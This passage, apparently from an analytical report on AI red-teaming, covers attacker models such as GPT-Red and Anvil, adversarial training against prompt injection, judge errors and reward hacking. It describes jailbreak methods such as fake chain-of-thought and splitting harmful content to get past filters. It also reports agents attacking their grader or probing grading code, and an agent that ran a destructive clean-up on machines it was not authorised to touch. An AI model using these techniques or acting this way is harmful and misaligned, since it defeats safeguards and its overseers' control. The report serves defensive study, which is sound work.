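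More capable models were better attackers. Their success depended on the capability gap between attacker and target, and it fell sharply once the target was more capable. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that attackers whose ability stays fixed, such as people, may become ineffective as models improve. That prediction assumes the trend also holds for human attackers.

That conclusion depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. One is that a person can be treated like a model with a certain score on a general test. But the same study found that success at attacking correlated with high scores in the social sciences, which suggests that persuasion matters. A gifted manipulator with average exam results might do much better than the curve predicts.

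The conclusion also assumes that people work unaided. In Anthropic's tests, the experts already used scripts and helper models, and future testers will have better ones. Their success will then depend on the combined ability of people and their tools, which can keep rising.

Capable models tend to come from developers who also spend more on safety training, which may explain some of the fall in success. If so, a very capable model with careless safeguards would still be easy to jailbreak. And an attacker does not always have to get past the main model, because many safeguards are much simpler filters. Anthropic's newer ones include linear probes, which do little more than add up weighted signals from inside the model. A person may still be able to beat a simple filter long after they can no longer jailbreak the model it protects.

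Finally, the study measures average success, but a developer has to worry about the best of many attackers, who may get through even when the average is close to zero. In Anthropic's public test in 2025, hundreds of people got past at least one question, and one entry was a universal jailbreak.

The same trend suggests that an attacker model should also fall behind if it stays the same while its targets improve. But the trend also gives developers an advantage, because the company with the most capable model can build the most capable attacker before anyone else can. People with weaker open-weight models would find the newest products harder to attack than older ones still in use.

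### Jailbreaks that nobody has used yet

Someone might accept all of this and still doubt that developers need such strong attackers. Companies can see many of the jailbreaks people try on their products. If those are mostly crude, ordinary testing may be enough.

The usual reply is that serious adversaries save their best jailbreaks, because the developer may notice a jailbreak when it is used and fix the weakness. Someone who wants attention will publish a jailbreak at once, but a group planning a major crime or a government's intelligence service has good reason to keep it secret until the benefit of using it justifies the risk of losing it. Governments have long treated unknown flaws in ordinary software this way. On this view, developers mostly see attacks from hobbyists and petty criminals, and don't see the most dangerous ones.

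A bounty shows only the jailbreaks that people were willing to submit for the price offered. Someone who could sell a jailbreak for more, or use it, would not submit it. A developer that runs its own attacker model doesn't have to compete with outside buyers for what the model finds. Anthropic had adversaries of this sort in mind when it set its red-teaming goal in February 2026. It wrote that it might need to stop people more sophisticated than its existing tests could imitate, and that it hoped to stay ahead of state-sponsored groups with large teams trying to defeat its safeguards.

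The argument is plausible but hard to test. Someone who accepts it can take many strong attacks as proof of the danger and few as a sign that adversaries are hiding them, so nothing developers see could count as evidence that the danger is small. Anvil's results help a little, since they show that serious jailbreaks remained after weeks of human searching, but they do not show that any criminal had found them.

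Saving a jailbreak is also risky for its owner. The 2026 comparison covered three generations of Anthropic's biology filters, and any of those updates could have made a saved jailbreak useless without its owner knowing. Frequent updates therefore push adversaries to use their jailbreaks soon. Saving makes most sense for someone who has several different jailbreaks, or one that exploits a weakness so basic that updates rarely fix it. Developers should most want to find these basic weaknesses, and an attacker model can help by trying each attack on several generations of a filter to see which still work.

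The argument gives a developer reason to test harder than the attacks it sees would justify, but not a reason to use machines for the testing. A large team of well-paid people with good access would meet the same need, and might be better at finding the unusual strategies that a determined adversary would hold in reserve.

### What human testers still do

Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks human testers remain necessary. The comparisons offer some support for this, because people did much of the work on the machine's side. They invented the contest scenarios in which GPT-Red beat the contestants. At Anthropic they chose the eight questions, decided how serious a leak had to be to count, and noticed that nine of the experts' successes had relied on helpers. An attacker model searches within a test that someone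 has designed, so even a very strong one will find nothing wrong with a new feature that nobody thinks to test.

OpenAI uses both human and automated attackers. Its 2024 account of red teaming describes outside experts exploring new models and judging unfamiliar risks, while automated methods produce many more examples. By 2026 the automated share had grown, but OpenAI still tested GPT-5.6 on attacks that people had written for the 2025 contest. This makes sense even when people are the weaker attackers, because if the same model wrote both the training attacks and the test, the test could miss every weakness that model tends to miss.

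Some of the machines' advantage also comes from access that developers could give to people. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers from the United States and Britain found weaknesses in Anthropic's filters before and after release. Anthropic let them try prototype safeguards before launch, along with several versions of the model, from unprotected to fully guarded, and concluded that this deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries. People in the GPT-Red contest and the biology bounty didn't have everything the machine had, so the results can't show how much of the gap would remain if they did.

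People may be most useful when they direct the machines. In tests described in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the AI safety research group FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for under $300 each in computing fees. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it drew detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of the questions in one area of harm, such as ransomware or explosives. Attacks guided by experts produced more universal jailbreaks than the others and carried over better from one area to another. The tests didn't include attackers that revise their attempts after each refusal, as GPT-Red and Anvil do, so expert guidance might add less to those systems. Anthropic could check this by giving Anvil the 18 strategies that only people used and counting how many it turns into serious jailbreaks.

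## Do the attacks they find make deployed models safer?

Finding a weakness makes a deployed model safer only if the developer fixes it and the fix also works against other attackers. The best-documented case is GPT-5.6, a family of models that OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks and released in July 2026. OpenAI's own tests suggest that the training worked very well. One outside test found almost no improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.5, but a similar test found a large improvement in the next model, GPT-6 Astra.

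### What the training did for GPT-5.6

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections for simulated jobs such as searching the web and handling email. OpenAI then mixed these jobs into GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, where the model had to ignore the injected instructions and still finish the user's task. OpenAI had already done this kind of adversarial training on a smaller scale, using attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. The GPT-Red paper dates their first use to GPT-5.2, but OpenAI's announcement dates it to GPT-5.3. By either date, GPT-5.1 was trained without these attacks, so it is the best baseline for judging the whole programme.

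The main results come from Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI's announcement, and an August update described in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). When these sources name a version, their figures are for Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% of attacks succeed |
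| GPT-Red's indirect injections | 3.77% of attempts succeed |
| OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark | Six times fewer failures than OpenAI's best model of four months earlier |
| Attacks, datasets and a whole type of work kept out of training | The model resists from just over 50% to 89% of attacks, depending on the set |
| Scenarios from the 2025 contest, with new attacks by GPT-Red | Under 4% of attempts succeed |
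| The same contest, with the original human attacks | No attack succeeds |

"Six times fewer" could describe a fall from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%. The range from 50% to 89% is the spread between easier and harder test sets, not a rise over time. The contest figure of under 4% is a share of attempts, whereas GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, so the drop between them looks larger than it was. Wallace and colleagues do report that attacks in the rerun contest succeeded less often with each release from GPT-5.3 onward. They also warn that all their tests contain some ambiguous or wrongly graded cases, so a few of the remaining failures may not be real.

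The largest change was in resistance to "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which planted text imitates the private reasoning a model writes before it answers, so that the model treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI's announcement gives rounder figures, with the attack's success rate falling from above 95% to below 10%. This result supports the case for attacker models, because a machine found a serious weakness and training on it largely fixed it.

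### General robustness, or skill at resisting one attacker?

GPT-5.6 could have achieved most of these scores by learning to recognise patterns specific to GPT-Red's attacks. If so, a criminal who attacked differently would succeed much more often than the scores suggest. Wallace and colleagues designed several tests to check for this, using cases kept out of training.

They measured how often each of a set of GPT-Red's attacks worked, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. A model that had only memorised its training attacks should do badly on the stronger ones. They also kept one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, out of training, along with all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs commands. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks even in its worst set, so some of what it learned carried over to unfamiliar work.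 But an assistant that gives way to almost half of the strong attacks in some setting is not safe to use there unsupervised.

GPT-Red still wrote all of these attacks. Its strongest attacks may share a style with its weaker ones, and its attacks on coding tasks may resemble its attacks on email tasks. The rerun contest has the same problem. GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6 during the test, which makes the test harder, but GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The 0.05% figure is the most circular, because GPT-Red wrote both the training attacks and the test attacks.

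The human attacks avoid this circularity, but people wrote them in 2025 against older models, so they weren't adapted to GPT-5.6. The most informative test would give skilled people, or another company's attacker, time to learn GPT-5.6's weak points and attack it.

Jailbreaks provide a rough check on how far the benefit spreads, because GPT-Red had less training on them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did. On injections hidden in search results and function calls, Sol scored 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.4 and 0.42 for GPT-5.1. OpenAI treats the jailbreak results as only a rough indication because it is still changing that test. Still, the contrast suggests that training on attacks improves a model, but mostly against attacks similar to those it trained on.

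OpenAI partly answered the objection that its testing was circular when it tested its next model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of jailbreak prompts, half of them written by an attacker that had supplied no training data. The attackers in its multi-turn jailbreak test were also held out, and OpenAI says they were quite different from the ones used in training. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests. The new attackers also came from inside OpenAI, so they may miss some of the same weaknesses as the old ones, but this is a much better test than using GPT-Red to attack a model trained on GPT-Red's own attacks.

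### What outside tests found

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, supplies the most useful outside evidence. According to TechFeed, it worked with Anthropic and with British and American government testers on a benchmark of 1,130 indirect prompt injections in 28 scenarios, covering coding, tool use and operating a computer. Anthropic published results for its own models and its rivals', which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). GPT-Red did not write these attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol was barely better at resisting them than the older GPT-5.5. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5.

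The cheaper versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, make the difference between the inside and outside tests clearer.

| Model | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, success per attempt | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The two columns count different things, so only the models' rankings can be compared, and these are reversed. Luna was the hardest of the three to break in OpenAI's test and by far the easiest in Gray Swan's. The gaps in OpenAI's column are under one percentage point and may not mean much. But Luna was more than twice as vulnerable as Sol to other people's attacks, and a developer relying on GPT-Red alone would not have known this. One possible explanation is that a smaller model learns an attacker's patterns more readily than the general rule behind them.

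Training on GPT-Red's attacks may still have helped. GPT-5.5 came after the precursors had begun supplying attacks, so comparing it with GPT-5.6 measures only what the latest step added. A Gray Swan score for GPT-5.1 would show much more about the programme as a whole. The results also call for some caution because Anthropic helped build the benchmark and its own models scored best. However, OpenAI's later figure for Sol is worse than Anthropic's, at 27.0% within 15 attempts on a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks.

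On that larger set, Astra's figure was 8.5%, less than a third of Sol's. OpenAI had further expanded its GPT-Red training for Astra, so this result is the best outside evidence so far that the approach produces general robustness. It is not conclusive, because Astra is also a more capable model, OpenAI taught it to recognise injections in other ways as well, and Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards enabled. To isolate the effect of GPT-Red's attacks, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the attacks and one without, which it has done only in the self-play experiments with smaller models.

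Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did better still, at 2.0% within 15 attempts. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 work as an example of the common kind of adversarial training, which uses attacks from people, prompted models or real use. If Anthropic was still working this way in 2026, a company can lead on this benchmark without training an attacker on GPT-Red's scale. Either way, GPT-5.6 had such an attacker and still scored behind Opus 5.

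The single-attempt figures also help defenders. One attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0%. Sol's failures must therefore cluster in certain scenarios. A developer who knows which scenarios these are can restrict what an agent does in them until training reduces the failures.

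### The cost in needless refusals

A model can also become harder to attack by turning down more legitimate requests. OpenAI says it checked GPT-5.6 for this with general capability tests and tasks designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, and found normal capabilities unaffected. It also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 while refusing fewer harmless ones. If so, users lost little usefulness when the models became more resistant to injection, which fits a training method that rewards finishing the task.

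Filters have had greater drawbacks. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, but acknowledges that they get in the way of some legitimate users. It lets those users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In a small experiment, Skye and Eam had GPT-6.1 Sol spend 12 hours retraining the stripped version of Gemma 4 12B to be safe again. On questions held back for the final test, harmful help fell from 470 of 663 judgments to one, compared with 26 for Google's official release. Needless refusals rose from none to 25 of 348, compared with eight for the official release. Skye and Eam had limited that rise to five percentage points. The chosen model stayed within the limit on the questions used during development, but its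 needless refusals rose by about seven points on the new ones. A developer who checks refusals only on familiar questions could therefore miss part of the increase.

### From jailbreaks to better filters

Anvil mostly attacks filters, so its findings are useful if they lead to filters that miss less. Anthropic had changed its filters in response to attacks before it had Anvil. Its first design judged inputs and outputs separately, so attackers divided the harmful meaning between question and answer so that neither looked dangerous alone. Anthropic replaced the two filters with one that reads the whole exchange, and human red-teamers then succeeded less often. Anthropic then added a first check that needs less computing and made other changes. The finished system used a fortieth of the computing that the exchange filter alone had needed, and it refused only 0.05% of real traffic. Knowing how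 the attacks worked let Anthropic fix the design, which was better than blocking each attack separately.

Published accounts of Anvil describe its discoveries in far more detail than the fixes that followed. Skye and Eam say that Anthropic also uses Anvil to design better safeguards. The clearest practical gain is faster testing, because engineers can use the library of past attacks to try several changes to a filter in the time one used to take. But in all three generations of the biology filters, Anvil found jailbreaks at least as serious as the ones people found, so the improvements between generations did not stop it.

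OpenAI draws a more direct link between search and repair. It spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. In an account of its preparations for Astra, OpenAI says the findings helped GPT-5.6's safeguards cover universal jailbreaks better. The evidence that machine findings improve filters comes mostly from companies' descriptions of their own work, so it is weaker than the before-and-after figures for prompt injection.

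### Defences that need no attacker

A company can protect people from many attacks without finding them first, most simply by limiting what an agent can do. TechRepublic recommends giving agents only the tools and access a task requires, having ordinary software check each action against the user's permissions, and requiring a person's approval for payments, data exports and deletions. GPT-Red's attack on the office vending machine worked because the agent accepted a message with false data about its sender. If the software that changes prices had checked the sender's login, the attack would have failed even though the agent accepted the message.

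OpenAI measured something similar by placing its models in simulated workplaces with unclear instructions and complicated permissions, and counting outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a bad outcome in 18.8% of cases. When OpenAI added a policy on when to stop and ask the user, the figure fell to 8.0%, and unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. The same policy reduced Astra's bad outcomes only from 3.4% to 3.0%, because Astra made few of these mistakes to begin with.

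Limits also protect against harm that involves no attacker. During OpenAI's internal use of Sol, a user authorised it to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it chose three others and ran a destructive clean-up on them without asking. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, although still rarely. A rule requiring approval for deletions would help prevent this, but training a model to ignore planted instructions would not.

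Another approach is to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, so that an agent treats an email as information and never as a command. This works well for summarising a web page, but it is harder when the user says "deal with the requests in my inbox", because the agent has to act on text that strangers wrote. The stricter the separation, the fewer jobs like this the agent can do.

Monitoring aims to catch misuse that gets past the other defences. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude follows each reply by answering a short question about whether the conversation was harmful and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged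 as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, it would catch about 780 of them and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so reviewers would need the urgency rating to decide where to start. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

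A developer can repair weaknesses quickly when other people report them. OpenAI says that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, adds a defence and tests again. Anthropic opened a programme for outside researchers to submit cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. But fast repair depends on someone reporting the weakness, and a criminal who has a good jailbreak will not report it.

These defences compete with attacker models for money, staff and computing, but they mostly complement them. VentureBeat reported that an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan broke Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment in 7.03% of single attempts without extra safeguards and 2.09% with them. Training makes attacks succeed less often, and restricting permissions limits the damage from those that still get through. An attacker model can also test the other defences. For example, a jailbreak that gets Claude to help might also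 get it to rate the conversation as harmless, and Anthropic could use Anvil to measure how often that happens.

A business deploying an agent should start by limiting what it can access. These limits are cheap and work even against undiscovered attacks. They help much less when someone wants instructions for making a weapon, because the answer itself does the harm and there is no later action to block. Developers then have to rely on refusal training, filters and monitoring, and a strong attacker is most useful for testing these defences. GPT-Red has so far specialised in prompt injection, where there are better alternatives, while Anvil works on requests for harmful information, where there are fewer.

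### When nobody can fix the weakness

Some weaknesses may have no complete fix. Schneier holds that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader of his blog replied that this has not been proved, and that the difficulty may lie in current designs, which take in trusted and untrusted text as a single stream. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI has admitted the problem may never be fully solved. It also reports that Opus 5 had no failures across 129 browser scenarios. That is an excellent result, but it would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%, even if the scenarios were independent and typical of real attacks.

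In other cases a fix exists but can't reach everyone. When Wallace and colleagues replayed GPT-Red's attacks on older GPT-5 models, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier ones. Customers who stay on an old model don't benefit from how a new one was trained. Open-weight models are harder still to fix, because the developer can't recall or update copies people have already downloaded.

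A developer that finds a weakness it can't repair can still block a wider range of requests and accept more needless refusals, remove the access that makes the attack harmful, or delay the product. Each option costs money or annoys customers, and the developer also has to keep the attack secret for as long as the weakness remains. The discovery makes people safer only if the developer is willing to take one of these steps. If it would release the product unchanged, it gains only a working attack that someone could steal.

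## Reward hacking: successes that are not real weaknesses

Some of the successes an attacker model reports do not reveal real weaknesses in the defender. The attacker may instead have found a gap in the test, or a mistake that the judge model keeps making. This reward hacking makes the attacker look stronger than it is. It can also harm the defender, which trains on the false successes along with the real ones.

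### Why an attacker learns to exploit its scoring

The developer wants the attacker to find real weaknesses, but software has to calculate the reward from something it can check, such as whether a simulated password reached an outside server or whether a judge model rated an answer as harmful. An attack that gets the same result without finding a real weakness earns the same reward. If fooling the judge is easier than breaking the defender, training will favour attacks that fool the judge.

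*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes ordinary AI agents that come across a flaw in the test setup while working on a task and then exploit it. An attacker model is at least as likely to find such flaws, because it spends its whole training probing for weak points.

The simplest way to cheat is to change something that no real attacker could control. For example, an attacker that could alter the defender's search tool during training would win easily and learn little about real web pages. GPT-Red's validity checks guard against this, because an invalid attack earns no more reward than a failed one. Wallace and colleagues say they assessed these checks and found them highly effective, but they publish no error rate.

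Badly built tests make cheating more likely. *Incident-Arena* (2026) reports that an agent running on Claude Opus 5 attacked the machine that graded it instead of doing its task, because the test's builders had left out the criteria for submitting an answer. (A later section covers OpenAI's agents that went looking for their own grading code.)

Checks on where an attack goes do not help when the test's rules are ambiguous. In one of OpenAI's tasks, the defender had to avoid symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese. The grading code counted the Chinese characters as a violation, although most people would say the defender did nothing wrong. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited such edge cases. In one training run, the attacker specialised in them, and OpenAI turned those attacks into one of the six benchmarks on which it reports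 GPT-5.6's resistance to direct injections. Some of the improvement on that benchmark may come from GPT-5.6 learning how the grader applies unclear rules.

In a jailbreak task, the attacker can also supply the forbidden content itself and ask the defender only to translate or reword it. The answer then contains dangerous text and scores as harmful, but the attacker has learned nothing. GPT-Red's training software rejects these attacks. It also rejects attacks that do not look like a plausible conversation with a user. This second filter can exclude attacks that real adversaries could use, such as the strings of characters computed by an algorithm that worked on some commercial models.

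Repeating one trick is a milder problem, since each success may be real. But a thousand successes with the same trick reveal only one weakness, so counting successes overstates what the attacker has found. OpenAI's main remedy was to train the attacker against many defenders at once.

### How a fairly accurate judge can be wrong about most successes

Even if a judge rarely makes mistakes, most of the successes it reports can be false. Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts on a well-defended model, and 1% of them succeed. If the judge correctly passes 90% of the successes and wrongly passes 3% of the failures, it reports 90 real successes and 297 false ones. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation works for any judge's error rates.

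| | Attempts | Reported as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 100 | 90 |
| Failures | 9,900 | 297 |
| Total | 10,000 | 387 |

Only 90 of the 387 reported successes, or 23%, are real. The judge labels 97% of all attempts correctly, but failures outnumber real successes by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on failures produces more false reports than true ones.

False positives make up a larger share of reported successes as the target model gets safer. With the same judge, 88% of reported successes would be real if one attempt in five worked, but only 3% if one in a thousand did. A judge that is good enough for testing a model with weak safeguards may therefore be nearly useless once those safeguards improve.

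Errors at this rate could account for most of the 3.77% success rate that GPT-Red's indirect injections achieved against GPT-5.6. OpenAI's scoring is probably more accurate, because ordinary code can often check whether a prompt injection worked. The reported success rate for direct injections was only 0.05%, so the scoring there can have wrongly counted at most about 0.05% of failed attempts as successes.

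Jailbreaks are harder to score because the judge has to decide whether a long answer really gives forbidden help. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automated judge against human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. The judge counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. At those error rates, about a quarter of the reported successes in the example would be real. The judge did worst on the topics where mistakes matter most, counting 7.6% of failed attempts on chemical threats as successes and missing a third of the real jailbreaks in biology.

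Results also depend heavily on the choice of judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier built for the purpose found 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models prompted to act as judges found between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. Two teams using different judges could therefore test the same model with the same attacks and publish very different success rates.

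Judges sometimes refuse to score a trial. In *Incident-Arena*, only 2,272 of 3,000 trials received scores from all four judges, because the companies' models refused to score the rest. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reduced this problem by using a judge without the usual refusals. A developer may therefore need an unguarded model for judging as well as for attacking.

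### What training does to the errors

A judge's mistakes usually follow a pattern. It might, for instance, overrate answers that begin helpfully and then say nothing useful. Training then pushes the attacker towards such answers, whereas random mistakes would only slow its training. In the example, 297 of the 387 rewards go to failures, so most of the training favours whatever those failures have in common.

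Suppose the attacker learns that pattern, and the judge now wrongly counts 30% of failed attacks as successes. If the attacker is no better at real attacks, the judge will report 3,060 successes, but only the same 90, or 3%, will be real. The reported success rate will rise from 3.9% to 30.6%, so the attacker will appear eight times as good without having found anything new. OpenAI scores GPT-Red's final attack in a fresh run, which helps to remove lucky results, but a judge that is consistently fooled by a pattern will make the same mistake in the new run.

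*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found errors on this scale in practice. The researchers attacked four open-weight models and had people read 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The readers agreed with the judge in 1,437 cases (22%), even though they counted partial compliance and instructions that wouldn't work as harmful. Human ratings of harm also showed no clear rise as the attacks were refined. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate relied on a very large number of attempts, and it ranked last after a correction for false successes.

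Schwinn and colleagues also tested four other judges on these answers and found them barely better than chance. That result probably exaggerates how bad the judges are in ordinary use, because one judge had already flagged every answer, which excluded the plain refusals that are easy to classify. Training against a flawed judge also doesn't always fail. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) reports an attacker whose answers became more harmful, even after a correction based on human checks.

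A defender can exploit a judge too. In GPT-Red's jailbreak tasks, the defender could learn to give dangerous information in a form that the judge rates as less harmful than it is. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* shows that this is possible in principle. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful answer reversed the chat-model judges' verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time. If the defender learned to do this, both sides would be earning rewards from the judge's mistakes, and the training figures would be a poor measure of safety.

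### Five judges instead of one

One remedy is to have several judges check each apparent success. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. A first judge guided the automated attacks and flagged 6,840 apparent successes. Five models, each from a different company, then judged these again, and Franco counted a success only if at least four of the five agreed. This left 3,217 successes, or 47% of those first flagged.

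The share that survived ranged from 15.5% to 93.8%, depending on the attack and the target. It was lowest for a method that rewrites a prompt after each refusal, for up to 12 rounds in eight parallel streams. The many attempts probably gave the first judge more chances to make a mistake. The method also stopped at the first apparent success, so a mistake could end the search before it reached a real weakness. The 93.8% came from the only set of attacks that used a different first judge, which may have been stricter.

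The five judges differed widely. GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% of the flagged answers and Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0%, so Franco would have reported about 4,550 successes with the first alone and about 1,370 with the second. The voting rule also affected which model looked weakest. It was Opus 4.8 if one vote was enough and Fable 5.1 if four were needed. Fable 5 did best under every rule, so that result is more reliable.

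A panel removes false successes, but it cannot find real ones that the first judge missed, because those are never passed to it. Agreement between judges is also weaker evidence than it seems. Schwinn and colleagues found kinds of request on which their judges were almost unanimous but wrong. Franco's judges are much more capable and come from different companies, so they may share fewer errors, but he checked only small samples by hand.

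### Designing the reward

*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) tests which parts of an attacker's training most affect its success, changing one part at a time and using four small open-weight models as targets. Two standard learning algorithms performed about equally well. Changing the reward or the attacker's number of steps often made much more difference. On one target, an all-or-nothing reward produced a 63% success rate, compared with 46% for a graded one, but the graded reward did slightly better on two other targets.

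Mohammedalamen and colleagues based the rewards on how closely the target's answer resembled a reference answer, which they had generated with a model that had little safety training. Similarity is easy to calculate, but it is only a proxy for harm. They chose it over judge models because of the errors that Schwinn's group found, but it has errors of its own. They acknowledge that some reference answers may themselves be refusals, which can inflate the success rate. They also suggest that the graded reward may have done worse on some targets because similarity was a poor guide to real success. The study is good evidence that the design of the reward drives the measured success rate, but weaker evidence about what makes an attacker better at causing real harm.

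A developer should therefore put more work into the scoring than into the choice of algorithm. People who train coding models already do much of this, because those models also learn to pass tests without solving the problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running submitted code in a separate environment, so that the model cannot tamper with the grader, and using an extra judge to look for cheating in passing solutions. Cheating scores zero, as in GPT-Red's training. Other judges check whether tasks that no attempt solved are hard or broken. An attacker's developer could similarly check tasks that the attacker wins suspiciously easily.

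### What false successes cost

False successes waste investigators' time and can make the defender worse. If a developer trains a model on the trick of asking for a reply in Chinese, the model may learn that such requests are attacks and start refusing Chinese speakers. When the defender is penalized for a harmless answer, it can often avoid the penalty only by answering less.

Answering fewer requests also makes a model look safer than it is. In Franco's main comparison, Opus 4.8 answered 91% of the hostile requests and Fable 5 only 56%. His strongest search method broke Opus 4.8 in 8.5% of all attempts and Fable 5 in 5.0%. Counting only the attempts that drew an answer, the rates were 10.1% and 9.7%, so most of Fable 5's advantage against this method came from not answering. Against a one-step persuasion attack, however, Fable 5 was much more robust than Opus 4.8 even when it answered,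 so some of its robustness was real.

Reward hacking can also give developers false comfort. Suppose the developer in the example finds the judge's blind spot and corrects it, so that the 2,970 false successes disappear. The reported success rate falls from 30.6% to 0.9%, but the model has not changed and the 90 real successes still work. Someone who sees only the two rates might conclude that the model has become 34 times safer. Worse, the attacker has spent its training on tricks that fool the judge and may have become less able to find real weaknesses. The developer could then release the model believing that a strong attacker had tried hard to break it and failed.

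### What human reviewers can catch

Human review works well against false successes because reviewers need to read only the reported successes, which in the original example means 387 answers instead of 10,000. Reading a random sample of them also helps. If 23 of 100 sampled successes are real, the developer can multiply the reported rate of 3.87% by 0.23 to get about 0.9%, close to the true 1%. Schwinn and colleagues recommend this correction and suggest collecting several apparent successes for each harmful request instead of stopping at the first.

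People can also notice problems that the scoring cannot detect, such as an ambiguous rule or an impossible task. When OpenAI replayed the human attacks from the 2025 contest against GPT-5.6, the grader reported one success, which Wallace and colleagues inspected and found to be a grading mistake. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) checked all their attacks by hand in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which also describes a trained attacker that raised its score without revealing a real weakness.

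Reviewers need to read whole answers, because about a fifth of the successes that Franco examined began with a refusal or a warning and then gave the forbidden information anyway. Someone who read only the first lines would have marked these successes as false.

Review is much less useful for finding what the judge missed. In the example, the 10 missed successes are hidden among 9,613 unflagged answers, so a random sample of 500 would include any of them less than half the time. Finding them requires a more sensitive judge, even if it raises more false alarms for people to check.

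Some decisions also need a specialist. The people who labelled answers for *AI Security Leaderboard* were experts in red teaming, not in chemistry or biology, and Schwinn's readers judged only whether the model had complied. An answer can pass either review and still be useless to a criminal because its instructions wouldn't work. For weapons questions, a developer needs an expert in the relevant science to decide which of the remaining successes are dangerous, ideally before training a model to refuse everything that resembles them.

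## Does skill at attacking AI carry over to other targets?

If an attacker model really can defeat safeguards, that skill may also be useful against targets its developer never had in mind. People who warn of "transferable offensive skill" can mean that a single attack works on many models, that the attacker can break systems it wasn't trained against, or that training for attack makes a model behave worse in general. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others, and it is weakest for the last.

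### One attack, many models

The most direct evidence comes from an early version of GPT-Red, which attacked nine defenders. Attacks that beat one defender did not always beat the others, though Wallace and colleagues give no overall rate.

This is only mildly reassuring. Suppose an attack written for one model has a one in ten chance of working on another. If the chances were independent, someone with 50 such attacks would have a 99.5% chance of having at least one that works (1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>). Real attacks tend to fail together, and trying 50 of them might alert the target's owner, but a collection can be dangerous even if most of the attacks in it fail.

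GPT-Red's training also gave it no incentive to write attacks that work on other models. It was rewarded for breaking the defender it was facing, and an attack that would have broken all nine defenders earned nothing extra. Attacks designed to carry over can do much better. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used open models to compute attacks that worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% of the time on Claude 2.

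Attacks seem to carry over most easily to weaker models related to the original target, as GPT-Red's did to older GPT models. A general method can also work on more models than any particular wording of it. Wallace and colleagues say that attacks imitating a model's own reasoning work reliably on a wide range of models, though an individual attack of this type may fail when copied from one model to another.

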